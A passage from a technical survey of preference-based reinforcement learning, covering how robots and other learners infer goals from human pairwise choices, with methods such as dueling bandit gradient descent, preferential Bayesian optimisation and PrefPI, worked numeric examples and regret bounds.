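An interactive version would have to run the current policy to produce new segments, because the stored ones may contain nothing close to what the person wants. It would also need a rule for picking pairs, such as information gain computed from a belief about z. Each change to B would change what z means, so the program would have to recompute that belief from all the answers so far. Speed is another obstacle. Fine-tuning took around ten hours, although on the walker it overtook the best earlier method after about one hour. A practical system might adjust only z while the person is answering, and retrain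 F and B between sessions.

On the four-legged robot, a preliminary online version averaged 665 points, compared with 284 for a standard method that learns a reward model and 847 for the offline version.

For comparison, OpTI-BFM chooses what to do next but leaves the representation alone. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, designed it for robots that receive a numerical reward at every step. The program fits z to the rewards by regression and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is in each direction. It then runs the policy with the most promising vector:

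next z = the z that maximises ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

Here ẑ is the current estimate, and ψ(s, z) is the discounted sum of features that the policy for z should collect from state s. The matrix V grows as the robot observes more features, so the second term is large for behaviour whose reward is still uncertain. The constant β sets how much the program favours such behaviour. At each step the program evaluates 128 candidate vectors and uses the best.

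On 12 simulated tasks, OpTI-BFM needed five episodes, or 5,000 steps, to match policies computed from 50,000 states with known rewards. Rupf and colleagues prove that its regret over n episodes grows roughly in proportion to √n, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes perfect pretraining and a reward linear in the features, and it covers only a version that changes z once per episode. That version learned more slowly in the tests.

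OpTI-BFM learned from 5,000 numbers over five episodes, far more than a person could supply. With choices, it would learn about z only from the differences between segment vectors, and each answer would give at most one bit. Its rule for measuring uncertainty could be adapted to these differences, and it would then have to pick two behaviours at a time.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

A passenger's choice between two rides shows what matters to them on that trip. Someone in a hurry may ignore how close the car gets to cyclists, even if they would care on other days. If the representation changes only in response to choices, it may lose information about cyclists.

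Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore ask people a question that does not depend on the task. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. The program trains a network φ to place those two close together and the third one further away, by minimising

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where A and P are the similar pair, N is the odd one out, d is the squared distance between their vectors, and α is a margin. If d(A, P) is 0.5, d(A, N) is 0.8 and α is 1, the loss is 0.7, and it disappears once the third trajectory is at least 1 further away than the second. The program then swaps A and P and adds the corresponding loss. Afterwards, ordinary pairwise choices train a Bradley–Terry reward model on top of φ.

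In simulation, a program answered both kinds of question using four hidden features, such as a robot arm's distance from a laptop. With 1,000 similarity queries, the representation predicted these features better than the alternatives, and reward models built on it predicted new choices better. With only 100 queries, the reward models for the robot arm did no better than guessing.

Bobu and colleagues also pre-trained representations on pairwise choices, with the same number of answers. These representations often did worse than a network with random weights, probably because they had picked up features that just happened to correlate with the preferred trajectories. FB-PbRL runs the same risk when choices change B, but B must also keep predicting visits across five million stored steps, which limits how far a few choices can distort it.

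In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity queries and made 100 pairwise choices between whole trajectories of a simulated robot arm. The shared representation was twice as predictive of the two relevant features as a random network. It also predicted the choices better, including those of people whose similarity answers were left out of training, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to decide which trajectories were most alike when both features changed at once. The researchers told participants which two features mattered and assigned their preferences, so the study does not show whether the method can discover features that nobody has named.

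### Learning from what people try out

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) introduces CLEA, a method that learns the representation from what people already do while setting up a robot, so they don't have to answer separate questions about similarity. Twenty-five participants designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot, by combining videos, sounds and head movements from a database of about 8,000. An interface displayed up to a hundred options at a time, and participants tried the ones that looked interesting on the robot. CLEA treats any two options that a person tried as similar to each other and different from one they ignored. It also treats any two ignored options as similar to each other and different from one the person tried. It trains the representation with the same kind of loss as SIRL.

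Participants tried out 73 options on average, spending about nine seconds on each. In the same sessions, they answered 15 questions by picking a favourite out of three, which took 27 seconds per question.

Dennler and colleagues tested the representation by having 42 new people each rank options of a single type (videos, sounds or head movements), five at a time, in ten rounds. Each ranking provides ten pairwise choices. For videos and sounds, combining CLEA with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, gave the best predictions. For head movements, CLEA did no better than a network with random weights. The researchers also measured how quickly a simple weighted sum of the features came to match a person's favourite signal. Representations that used CLEA did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but CLEA alone did best in only one. The best combination seems to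 depend on the type of signal, so a designer would still need some preference data to choose one.

These people expressed their own tastes, which makes the evidence more realistic than in the SIRL study. The training signal is less clear, though, because a person may ignore an option they overlooked, or try one out of curiosity about what the robot can do. People who already know their robot may not explore at all. Both studies tested how well a representation captures preferences, but neither trained a policy on that representation.

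### When the feature that matters is missing

Suppose a passenger likes speed but dislikes motorways, and the machine describes rides only by their speed and smoothness. Motorway rides are faster, so by avoiding them the passenger keeps choosing the slower ride. The machine infers that the passenger dislikes speed and drives slowly through side streets. More choices of the same kind strengthen this mistaken inference.

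Choosing queries by expected information gain can make this worse. Two equally fast and smooth rides, only one of which uses a motorway, would reveal the mistake. But they are identical in the machine's representation, so the expected information gain is zero and the machine never shows the pair. A designer could show a few such pairs twice. A passenger who doesn't care would often switch between answers, while one who cares about something missing from the representation would keep picking the same ride.

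A person can teach the robot a missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) lets people provide input about one new feature at a time, and the robot adds each feature to its set before updating the reward. This works when the person can tell what is missing. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) instead learns rewards without predefined features, so that a robot on a factory floor is not limited to what its designers anticipated. The robot then has to learn from the same answers which features matter and how much each one matters.

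A feature can also be in the representation but poorly taught. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee, moving the cup past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. The demonstrations look the same either way. The robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

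A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with pairwise choices. The robot starts out confident about the weights of the well-taught features, completely uncertain about those of the poorly taught ones, and nearly certain that features a language model labels irrelevant have weights near zero. Choosing pairs by information gain therefore favours those that differ in the poorly taught features, and the robot tells the person to focus on these features. In simulation, this starting belief improved results by up to 30.8% over standard query selection with few queries. Both the belief and the explanations helped in a user study. But the method assumes that every relevant feature is on the list. If the language model wrongly labels one irrelevant, the robot starts out nearly certain that it doesn't matter and also tells the person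 to focus on other features.

Learned representations such as B do not depend on a list written by a person, but they can still leave out information that matters. FB-PbRL checked for this by fitting the true rewards as weighted sums of B, and found small average errors. The smallest error, 0.0004, was for the bottom-right room of the maze, where the policy failed almost completely. Hardly any stored states lie near that goal, so predicting zero reward everywhere would also have given a tiny error.

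*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for tasks with known rewards. When the features cannot express a reward exactly, the usual fit gives the most weight to the most common states and may predict low rewards for rare good ones. The paper's method, BLS, keeps the representation frozen but adjusts z so that good states score above bad ones, while staying close to the usual fit. It improved 18 of 20 tasks on one benchmark and 42 of 45 on another. Its loss compares every good state with every bad one, much as a chooser would, and choices also reveal the order of rewards more directly than their size. This suggests that choices could help when a representation fits the reward poorly.

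Retraining B, as FB-PbRL does, could in principle add a feature that pretraining left out, provided that the stored segments differ in that feature and the robot's sensors record it. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants the robot to carry a mug low over the table because it is their favourite. If nothing in the robot's state distinguishes this mug from others, no change to the representation will let the robot learn when to carry a mug low.

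## Searching the space of policies by comparison alone

Most of the methods so far use the chooser's answers to estimate something, such as a reward or a task vector, and then look for the policy that does best according to that estimate. A machine can instead use the answers directly to guide its search. It tries a variant of its current policy and moves towards the variant if the chooser prefers it. Expert-Only, the slower search in the 2011 maze experiment, worked this way.

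### One step towards the winner

The simplest method of this kind is dueling bandit gradient descent, which Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, designed for search engines. A search engine can mix the results of two ranking functions into one list and infer from the clicks which function the user preferred, so comparisons cost almost nothing. The program keeps a single vector of parameters w and repeats three steps:

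1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Compare w with the variant w′ = w + δu.
3. If w′ wins, replace w with w + γu. Otherwise keep w.

The constant δ sets how far the variant is from the current point, and γ sets how far the program moves after a win. The program replaces any point outside the permitted region with the nearest point inside it.

Suppose a car's driving style depends on two settings, currently (1, 2), and the passenger's ideal is (2, 1). The utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal, so it starts at −2. With δ = 0.5 and the direction u = (0.6, −0.8), the variant is (1.3, 1.6), with a utility of −0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the passenger prefers it 76% of the time, and with γ = 0.1 a win moves the settings to (1.06, 1.92). If the program draws the opposite direction, the variant is (0.7, 2.4), with a utility of −3.65, and it wins 16% of the time. Wrong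 answers sometimes move the settings the wrong way, but right answers are more common. Yue and Joachims prove that the average step over all directions points up the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the variant's probability of winning.

They measure regret by how often people would prefer the best parameters w* to the ones shown. Each query adds P(w* over w) − ½ and P(w* over w′) − ½, so it can add at most 1. After T queries, the expected total is at most

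2λ √(26RdL) · T^(3/4)

where d is the number of parameters, R is the radius of the permitted region, and L is the most that the probability of winning can change per unit of distance. The factor λ approaches 1 as T grows. The average regret per query therefore shrinks like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries. Doubling the number of parameters means four times as many queries for the same average. With ten parameters, R = 1 and L = 0.25, the bound only drops below the maximum of 1 after about 67,600 queries. Actual performance can be much better than the bound, but a guarantee of this kind is of little use to someone who can ask a passenger fifty questions.

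The proof assumes that utility is a smooth, strictly concave function of the parameters, so it has only one peak. It also assumes that the probability of a choice follows a symmetric S-shaped curve, such as the logistic function. A ranking function with a few weights may come close to meeting the first assumption, but a neural network policy generally does not, because networks with almost identical weights can behave very differently.

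Regret grows more slowly under stronger assumptions about the utility. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), Kumagai reduced it to about √(T log T) in 2017 for utilities that are smoother and more sharply curved. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) allows the utility to change between queries, as a user's tastes might. Its program compares w + δu with w − δu and steps towards the winner, so every answer moves the parameters. Its regret, measured in lost utility, grows as T^(3/4) in general. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this falls to T^(2/3) if the utility is either smooth or strongly curved, and to √T if it is both. Halving the average regret per query takes 16 times as many queries at the T^(3/4) rate, but only four times as many at √T.

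Yue and Joachims tested their method with a program making the choices. In 50 dimensions, with the best step size, the average regret per query ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across five utility functions, compared with about 1 for random parameters. A similar method that received the exact probability of winning, instead of a single answer, performed about the same over 100,000 queries. This suggests the random directions slow the search more than errors in the answers do. In 50 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically only about a seventh of the steepest slope.

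A second test used real search data with 367 features per document, and a program compared the rankings. All twenty combinations of step sizes produced final scores between 0.557 and 0.595 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, so the step sizes did not need precise tuning.

### How many runs a ranking needs

Dueling bandit gradient descent takes each step after a single comparison and relies on later ones to correct its mistakes. The search in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014) instead collects enough comparisons to make each step reliable. It uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a generation of candidate policies from a normal distribution over the parameters, keeps the best few, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards them. CMA-ES needs only the ranking of the candidates, so comparisons can replace rewards.

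To rank a generation, the program holds a race. In each round, every policy still in the race makes one new run. After n runs each, the estimated probability that policy A beats policy B is the share of all n² pairings of their runs that A wins. With probability 1 − η, the true value stays within

c = √( ln(2K²N / η) / (2n) )

of this share for every pair throughout the race, where K is the number of policies and N is the maximum number of runs per policy. A pair is settled when the interval no longer includes 50%. The program stops comparing a pair once it is settled, or once it is clear for both policies whether they are among the best. A policy leaves the race when none of its pairs remain open.

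Suppose there are seven policies, N is 1,000 and η is 5%. If A wins 60% of the pairings, settling the pair takes 725 runs of each policy. At 75% it takes 116 runs, and at 90% it takes 46. (The theorem in the paper gives half these numbers, but with so few runs the interval would still include 50%.)

With 725 runs each, two policies have 525,625 pairings of runs, which a program can easily compare. A person could instead compare A's first run with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on, for a total of 725 answers. The guarantee would be equally strong, because the n² pairings contain only 2n independent runs. But if all 21 pairs of policies were this close, one generation would still take about 15,000 answers.

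The experiments used looser settings, with seven policies, at most 100 runs each, and an η of 20%. By the formula above, these settings allow a decision between two policies only if one beats the other at least 73% of the time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that near-certainty is unnecessary, since later generations can undo a bad selection. Their guarantee covers only one generation, not the whole search.

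More runs do not solve the majority problem, because the race would still pick the steady policy A from the first section over policy B, which has a higher expected return. To deal with cycles, the program ranks policies by how many others they beat, which leaves A, B and C tied in their cycle.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues defend this approach with a version of the simulated cancer treatment from *APRIL*, a task in which average returns mean little. A two-parameter policy sets the dose. Earlier researchers had given the patient's death an arbitrary reward of −60. Busa-Fekete and colleagues instead had a program compare whole six-month treatments. A treatment the patient survived beat one in which the patient died. If the patient survived both, one treatment beat the other only if it was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise each treatment got half a win.

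After 10,000 simulated treatments, no other method in the test produced a policy that was better on both toxicity and tumour size. In a less deadly version of the task, the methods that learned from comparisons kept more patients alive than those that learned from the reward. But they scored no higher on the reward than random or constant doses, so the reward was evidently a poor description of the goal.

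### A model of utility over the parameters

Both methods make little use of old answers. Dueling bandit gradient descent discards each answer after one step, and the other method runs a new race in each generation. Bayesian optimisation keeps all the results and uses them to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on the parameters. A formula called the acquisition function then picks the parameters to try next, based on this model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned real hardware this way. Engineers usually measure performance as a number, but preferential Bayesian optimisation uses pairwise choices instead.

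The method estimates a utility for each full set of policy parameters. The set with the highest estimated utility defines a policy, so the machine does not have to solve a reinforcement learning problem.

The model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown utilities of any set of parameter vectors as jointly normal. Their correlation depends on how far apart the vectors are, often through the formula

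k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. The probability of a choice is

P(x over x′) = Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / (√2 σ) )

where f is the utility, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the size of the chooser's random error about each option. If x leads by exactly σ, it wins 76% of the time. With this formula, the updated belief is no longer normal. The program therefore finds the most probable utilities given all the answers and fits a normal distribution around them. A popular acquisition function then picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, which is the same idea as *APRIL*'s expected utility of selection.

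Searching is harder with many parameters because the distances between policies grow. Suppose each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ is 0.5. With two parameters, the utilities of two randomly chosen policies have a correlation of about 0.5, so an answer about one is informative about the other. With 33 parameters, the correlation at the typical distance is about 0.00002. Almost every untested policy then looks equally uncertain, and a program that searches the whole space keeps trying distant policies unrelated to what it has learned.

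Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, restrict the search to the neighbourhood of a good policy. They tried three ways of doing this:

- TuRPBO searches a box around the best policy so far. The box grows after several wins in a row and shrinks after several losses.
- GIPBO makes as many local comparisons as there are parameters, then takes a fixed step up the estimated slope.
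- PrefSQP also estimates how the slope changes, which lets it judge how far to move in each direction.

GIPBO and PrefSQP resemble dueling bandit gradient descent, but they compute each step from all the answers so far. GIPBO also tries to choose the comparisons that reveal the most about the slope. How much a comparison reveals depends on which option the person picks, whereas in ordinary Bayesian optimisation it doesn't depend on the measured result, so GIPBO has to refit its model for both possible answers to every candidate query. On a test problem with 32 parameters, GIPBO took more than four hours of computing this way, compared with about nine minutes for TuRPBO. For larger problems, the researchers let GIPBO pick its comparisons at random.

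A program answered all the queries, with random errors. The local methods did best on problems with many parameters and rapidly varying utility. On smooth problems, searching the whole space worked as well or better, and a local search that started in a bad place could get stuck there.

Two tests searched for policies for simulated walking robots, Hopper with 33 parameters and Walker2D with 102, by comparing whole trajectories. Each search started from the best of a set of random policies, 165 for Hopper and 510 for Walker2D, and then used 330 comparisons for Hopper and 1,020 for Walker2D. TuRPBO found the best final policy in both cases. The local methods also tried fewer bad policies during the search, which matters if a real robot can fall over. They were less reliable without the random policies to start from. Menn and colleagues therefore recommend local search when a reasonable controller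 already exists.

### Searching behaviours with people

A robot can also reduce the number of dimensions by searching a behavioural representation instead of the policy's parameters. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with CMA-ES-IG, which combines CMA-ES with an information-gain objective. An autoencoder compresses recorded trajectories into short vectors, which CMA-ES-IG then searches.

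Ordinary CMA-ES draws its candidates from around the current average, so they often look alike and people make mistakes in ranking them. Choosing queries by information gain makes the options easy to tell apart, but it favours options that are far apart from each other and tied under the current estimate of what the person wants. As that estimate improves, such options tend to be mediocre, so the behaviour the robot shows does not improve with it.

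CMA-ES-IG draws a large number of candidates from the CMA-ES distribution, groups them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. The options are therefore distinct, and they improve as the distribution moves. The program also updates a Bayesian belief about the person's weights and uses it to predict which option is their favourite.

In simulation, a program ranked four options at a time, 30 times. Each ranking amounts to six pairwise choices, for a total of 180. Information gain recovered the program's preferences most accurately with four or eight dimensions, while CMA-ES-IG did better with 16 or 32. At 32 dimensions, CMA-ES-IG produced each query in 5 milliseconds instead of 6 seconds. CMA-ES-IG also showed better options on average in every case.

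Fourteen people then taught two real robots their own preferences by ranking three trajectories at a time. A robot arm handed them objects, with behaviour described by four numbers, and a small tabletop robot expressed emotions through gestures, described by six. The table shows their average ratings:

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapts to my input (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
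| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with information gain on ease of use. Participants ranked information gain last overall, apparently because they wanted to see progress as well as clear differences. However, the study measured opinions about the teaching process, not how good the final behaviour was. The method also relies on a collection of recorded trajectories that already perform the task in varied ways.

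### One new run per comparison

Some policies take so long to judge that the number of runs matters more than the number of comparisons. A person testing an exoskeleton, for example, has to walk in it for a while to judge each policy. In SFIHILO, the method Park and Collins (2026) present in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, the wearer compares each new policy with the previous one, called the anchor, and the new policy then becomes the next anchor. A hundred comparisons therefore take 101 runs instead of 200, but the wearer has to remember how the previous policy felt.

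SFIHILO combines learning from comparisons with a model that predicts how a control policy will affect the wearer, for instance their energy use or fatigue. A second model learns from the wearer's choices how much they value each effect. The program needs both models to pick useful queries, because a comparison between two outcomes may be very informative in theory but is no use if the program cannot predict which policy would produce them. The program therefore estimates how much trying each candidate policy would improve both models in the region where the wearer's preference is still unclear.

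Park and Collins have so far tested SFIHILO only on simulated users. With eight outcomes to weigh, it needed 413 comparisons to predict 90% of new choices correctly, while standard information gain needed 563 and random queries 958. At two minutes per run, 413 comparisons would take about 14 hours. The test included many nearly tied pairs. On pairs with clearer differences, about 50 comparisons were enough.

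The extra models are useful when the device changes. If a new safety limit rules out the best policy, dueling bandit gradient descent would have to resume its search with new questions. SFIHILO can look for the best permitted policy under its existing models. In a test with 210 sets of restrictions on the eight control parameters, its query rule led to better policies than information gain or random queries. Leaving relevant outcomes out of the models increased the errors sharply, while adding irrelevant ones did little harm.

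### Moving a pretrained policy to new behaviour

All these searches can only build on behaviour that the chooser has seen. If a robot always carries a cube about 10 cm above the table, no comparison of its runs will include one at 20 cm. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches that height gradually, by asking the chooser about new runs after each change to the policy.

PrefPI starts from a pretrained diffusion or flow-matching policy. These networks begin with random noise and turn it into a sequence of movements over several steps. Each round works as follows:

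1. The robot performs the task 30 to 50 times.
2. The chooser selects the runs they like best, about 40% of them.
3. The program trains the network in two modes: a preferred mode on the selected runs and a general mode on all successful runs so far.
4. The robot combines the two modes into its next policy.

The combination, called classifier-free guidance, exaggerates the difference between the modes:

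output = general + w × (preferred − general)

With w = 1, the robot would imitate the selected runs. Rho and colleagues used w = 5. As a simplified example, if the general mode would lift the cube by 1 cm in the next movement and the preferred mode by 1.2 cm, the robot lifts it by 2 cm. The next round of choices then starts from runs that lift the cube higher.

In an idealised version of the method, guidance multiplies the probability of each run by gʷ, where g is the run's chance of being selected. Better runs have a higher g, so Rho and colleagues can prove that a larger w never lowers expected utility. Multiplication can make a rare behaviour common, but it cannot produce one that had zero probability. Whether the method can produce new behaviour depends on how well the network generalises.

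On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 runs raised the cube's average maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. The initial heights had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm, so if they were normally distributed, the original policy would have reached 19.8 cm about once in a thousand runs. In another test, five rounds of 30 runs cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. In most rounds, the robot still succeeded in over 90% of attempts.

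The 150 labels in each test came from selecting 20 runs out of 50 in each of three rounds, not from pairwise choices. Each selection conveys about 45 bits, so a chooser who compared one pair at a time would need at least 46 answers per round, or 138 in total. The preferences were measurable criteria, such as height or speed, and a person judging by eye would make more mistakes. The paper describes no user study.

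In simulation, Rho and colleagues gave several methods the same number of labels. Repeatedly imitating the selected runs, without guidance, barely changed the behaviour. PrefPI produced the largest change on two of three tasks. On the third, reinforcement learning with a learned reward model moved the robot further and succeeded more often, but used about twice as many runs. PrefPI's success rate on that task fell to about 30%.

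### Memory, choices and dimensions

The table compares the methods by what they keep between queries and by the size of their tests. The counts are not the minimum each method needs, and the tasks differ widely in difficulty.

| Method | What it keeps | Choices in tests | Dimensions | Chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit gradient descent | Current parameters | Up to 100,000 | 50 and 367 | Program |
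| Evolutionary search with racing | Search distribution, runs of the current generation | Many per run, over 10,000 runs | 2 | Program |
| Local preferential Bayesian optimisation | All answers, utility model over parameters | 330 and 1,020, after random trials | 33 and 102 | Program |
| CMA-ES-IG | Search distribution, belief about weights | 180, as 30 rankings (simulation) | 4 to 32; 4 and 6 with people | Program; 14 people |
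| SFIHILO | All answers and outcomes, two models | 1,000 | 8 | Program |
| PrefPI | Retrained network, successful runs | 150 labels | 467 million trainable weights | Measured criteria |

PrefPI adjusts by far the most numbers with the fewest labels. It can do this because pretraining has already taught the network ways to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate a direction among them. The method therefore depends on how varied those ways are. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of a simulated policy on separate sets of demonstrations, both with an average height of 15 cm. The heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other. PrefPI raised the more varied policy to about 24 cm with a success rate above 85%. The less varied policy reached about 20 cm, and by then it failed in about half of its attempts.

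## Proofs of convergence to the best policy

A test shows how a method performed on the tasks that researchers tried. A proof covers every task that meets its assumptions, but proofs differ in what they promise:

- Eventual discovery means that the machine will try the best policy at some point.
- Bounded regret means that the total loss during learning grows more slowly than the number of queries, so the average loss per query shrinks towards zero.
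- Bounded simple regret means that after a given number of queries, the recommended policy is at most a stated amount worse than the best one.
- Last-iterate convergence means that the policy in use in the latest round approaches the best one, without any averaging over rounds.

Eventual discovery is the weakest guarantee. If the number of policies is finite, a program that tries random policies forever achieves it without learning anything. Regret matters to a passenger who has to sit through every ride, but low total regret is not enough to identify which ride to keep. Suppose a machine shows perfect rides except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it shows a terrible one. After T rounds it has shown only about √T terrible rides, but a session that stops at round 100 ends on one.

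Someone who wants a finished policy needs a bound on simple regret. A bound on total regret gives a weaker guarantee. If the machine recommends a policy picked at random from those it has used, its expected simple regret is the total regret divided by the number of rounds. In the example, a policy picked this way after 100 rounds has a 10% chance of being terrible.

### The 2011 proof on a chain of states

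Akrour and colleagues proved that their 2011 method eventually finds the best policy on RiverSwim, a toy problem with N states in a row. The swimmer starts in the leftmost state and has to reach the rightmost one, and a policy specifies a move left or right in each state. In this version every move succeeds, so the swimmer never gets past the first state where the policy specifies a move left. The position of that state, ℓ, determines the swimmer's whole behaviour. The behavioural representation is a row of ℓ ones followed by zeros, and the chooser always prefers the policy with the larger ℓ.

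The robot creates new policies by mutation, flipping each of the N actions in its best policy with probability 1/N. To get further, it must flip the action in state ℓ, which happens with probability 1/N, and leave all the earlier actions alone. There are fewer than N − 1 of those, so

P(further) ≥ (1/N) · (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) > 1/(eN)

The last step holds because (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) falls towards 1/e as N grows but never reaches it. With ten states, each mutation has at least a 3.7% chance of getting the robot at least one state further, so the robot needs at most about 27 mutations on average to do so and at most about 245 to reach the end. A completely random policy goes right in the first nine states once in 512 attempts, so the saving is small. But with 30 states, mutation takes at most about 2,400 attempts and random guessing takes about 537 million.

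These attempts are the robot's own trial runs, which nobody has to watch. If it made 70 attempts between demonstrations, as in the maze experiment, it would find a better policy more than 92% of the time.

The robot must then choose to show that policy. It picks the candidate with the highest J + αE, the return estimate plus the weighted diversity term. Suppose the chooser has seen policies that reach states 2, 5 and 6. The ranking problem gives each policy a lead of 1 over the one before and spreads that lead evenly over the states in between. States 3, 4 and 5 get a weight of 1/3 each, state 6 gets 1, and the other states get 0.

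A new policy that reaches state 7 has an estimated return of 2, the same as the current best policy, because state 7 has no weight yet. The diversity term breaks the tie. E is −1 for any policy already shown and −0.77 for the new one, so the new policy scores 2 − 0.77α and the current best scores 2 − α.

The new policy also has to beat untried policies that turn back early. A policy that never leaves the first state has a J of 0 and an E of 0, so it scores 0. The new policy would beat it if α were 2 but lose to it if α were 3. The proof therefore assumes that α is small enough. The method does not ensure this, because it raises α after every success, and every step forward on this chain is a success.

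The proof also assumes that the chooser never errs, and it depends on the chain being simple. In the chain, flipping one action is always enough to take the next step towards the goal, and each step improves the ranking. In a maze, a robot may have to move away from the target first, and a neural network does not store a separate action for each state, so a mutation has no single action to flip.

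### Why regret can grow as √T

Later proofs apply to a much wider range of environments. Most assume that utility is a weighted sum w·φ of known features φ and that choices between whole trajectories follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The machine fits w to the answers and keeps a confidence set, which contains all the weights that remain plausible. This set shrinks only along the directions in which the compared trajectories differ. To keep track of this, the machine computes a matrix

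V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

where x is the difference between the features of the two trajectories in a query, and λI is a small starting value. The uncertainty about the utility gap between any two options with feature difference x is then

β √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

where β grows slowly with the number of answers. Suppose the features are speed and smoothness, λ is 1, and 99 queries have compared rides that differed by one unit of speed and were equally smooth. V is now 100 in the direction of speed and still 1 in the direction of smoothness. Apart from the change in β, the uncertainty about speed has fallen to a tenth, while the uncertainty about smoothness has not fallen at all.

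The regret bound follows in three steps. First, the machine keeps every policy that could still be the best, so with high probability it keeps the best one. Second, it shows the two remaining policies whose utility gap is most uncertain. Neither can be much worse than the best policy, or the machine would have ruled it out, so the loss in that round is at most a constant times the uncertainty. Third, each query reduces the uncertainty that prompted it. Along a single direction, the uncertainty at the nth query is about 1/√n, which sums to about 2√T over T queries. If d directions share the queries equally, the total is d · 2√(T/d) = 2√(dT). Since β also grows roughly as √d, the regret is of order d√T. The corresponding rate for dueling bandit gradient descent, which does not fit a utility, was T^(3/4).

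### Regret bounds for whole environments

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Sui and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Its method keeps one belief about how the environment responds to actions and another about the utility of each action in each state. It samples an environment and a utility from these beliefs and computes the best policy for them, then does this again to get a second policy. A person compares one run of each. The two policies tend to differ when the beliefs are uncertain, and the method explores less as the beliefs become more certain.

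If some utility explains the choices through a logistic model, the estimates converge to it, and the regret after T time steps is of order

h S √(A T log(SAT)) + h √(S A T log T / c₀)

where h is the length of a run and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the known bound for a similar learner that receives rewards. The second is the additional cost of learning from choices, and it depends on c₀, the rate at which comparisons provide information. The result is asymptotic, so it does not specify how many queries it takes before the bound applies. The proof also requires information about every direction of the utility to accumulate at comparable rates. That is hard to reconcile with low regret, because a machine that has learned to avoid an action gathers less and less information about it.

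The method is easy to run in small environments. Novoseller and colleagues tested it on a six-state RiverSwim and on random environments with ten states and five actions, using a program that compared whole trajectories and sometimes made errors. The method clearly outperformed an earlier one that explores uniformly, and it did almost as well as a learner that saw the rewards. In RiverSwim, it sometimes did worse when the choices were nearly free of errors, because wrong answers can help the machine abandon a safe but mediocre policy.

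*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses confidence sets to prove regret bounds that do not depend on an unspecified waiting period. If the machine knows how the environment responds to actions, its regret is at most of order κd√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. If it must also learn how the environment responds, the bound gains terms that increase with the numbers of states and actions, but it still grows as √T. The features can describe a whole trajectory, for example whether a ride included more than two sudden stops, so the best policy may depend on what has already happened.

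The factor κ reflects how little a clear-cut choice reveals about the size of a utility gap. It is 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap, where the curve is flattest. This makes κ about 22 if two options can differ by at most 3 units of utility, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10.

The other constants are large too. Suppose there are only two features, and the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1. At 95% confidence, the bound for known dynamics is larger than the worst possible regret until the machine has made a few million queries.

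The paper contains no experiments. The method is hard to run because it has to search all the remaining policies for the most uncertain pair. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that this search is intractable even in environments small enough to list every state in a table.

### Randomised exploration

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour replace the search with random noise. Each round of their method works as follows:

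1. The program draws a random set of weights, with more variation in directions where V is small.
2. Reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy for these weights.
3. The chooser compares one run of the new policy with one run of the previous policy.
4. The program refits the weights to all the answers.

The noise sometimes makes an uncertain policy look better than it is, so the machine tries that policy and learns more about it. In the proof, this happens often enough to replace the search.

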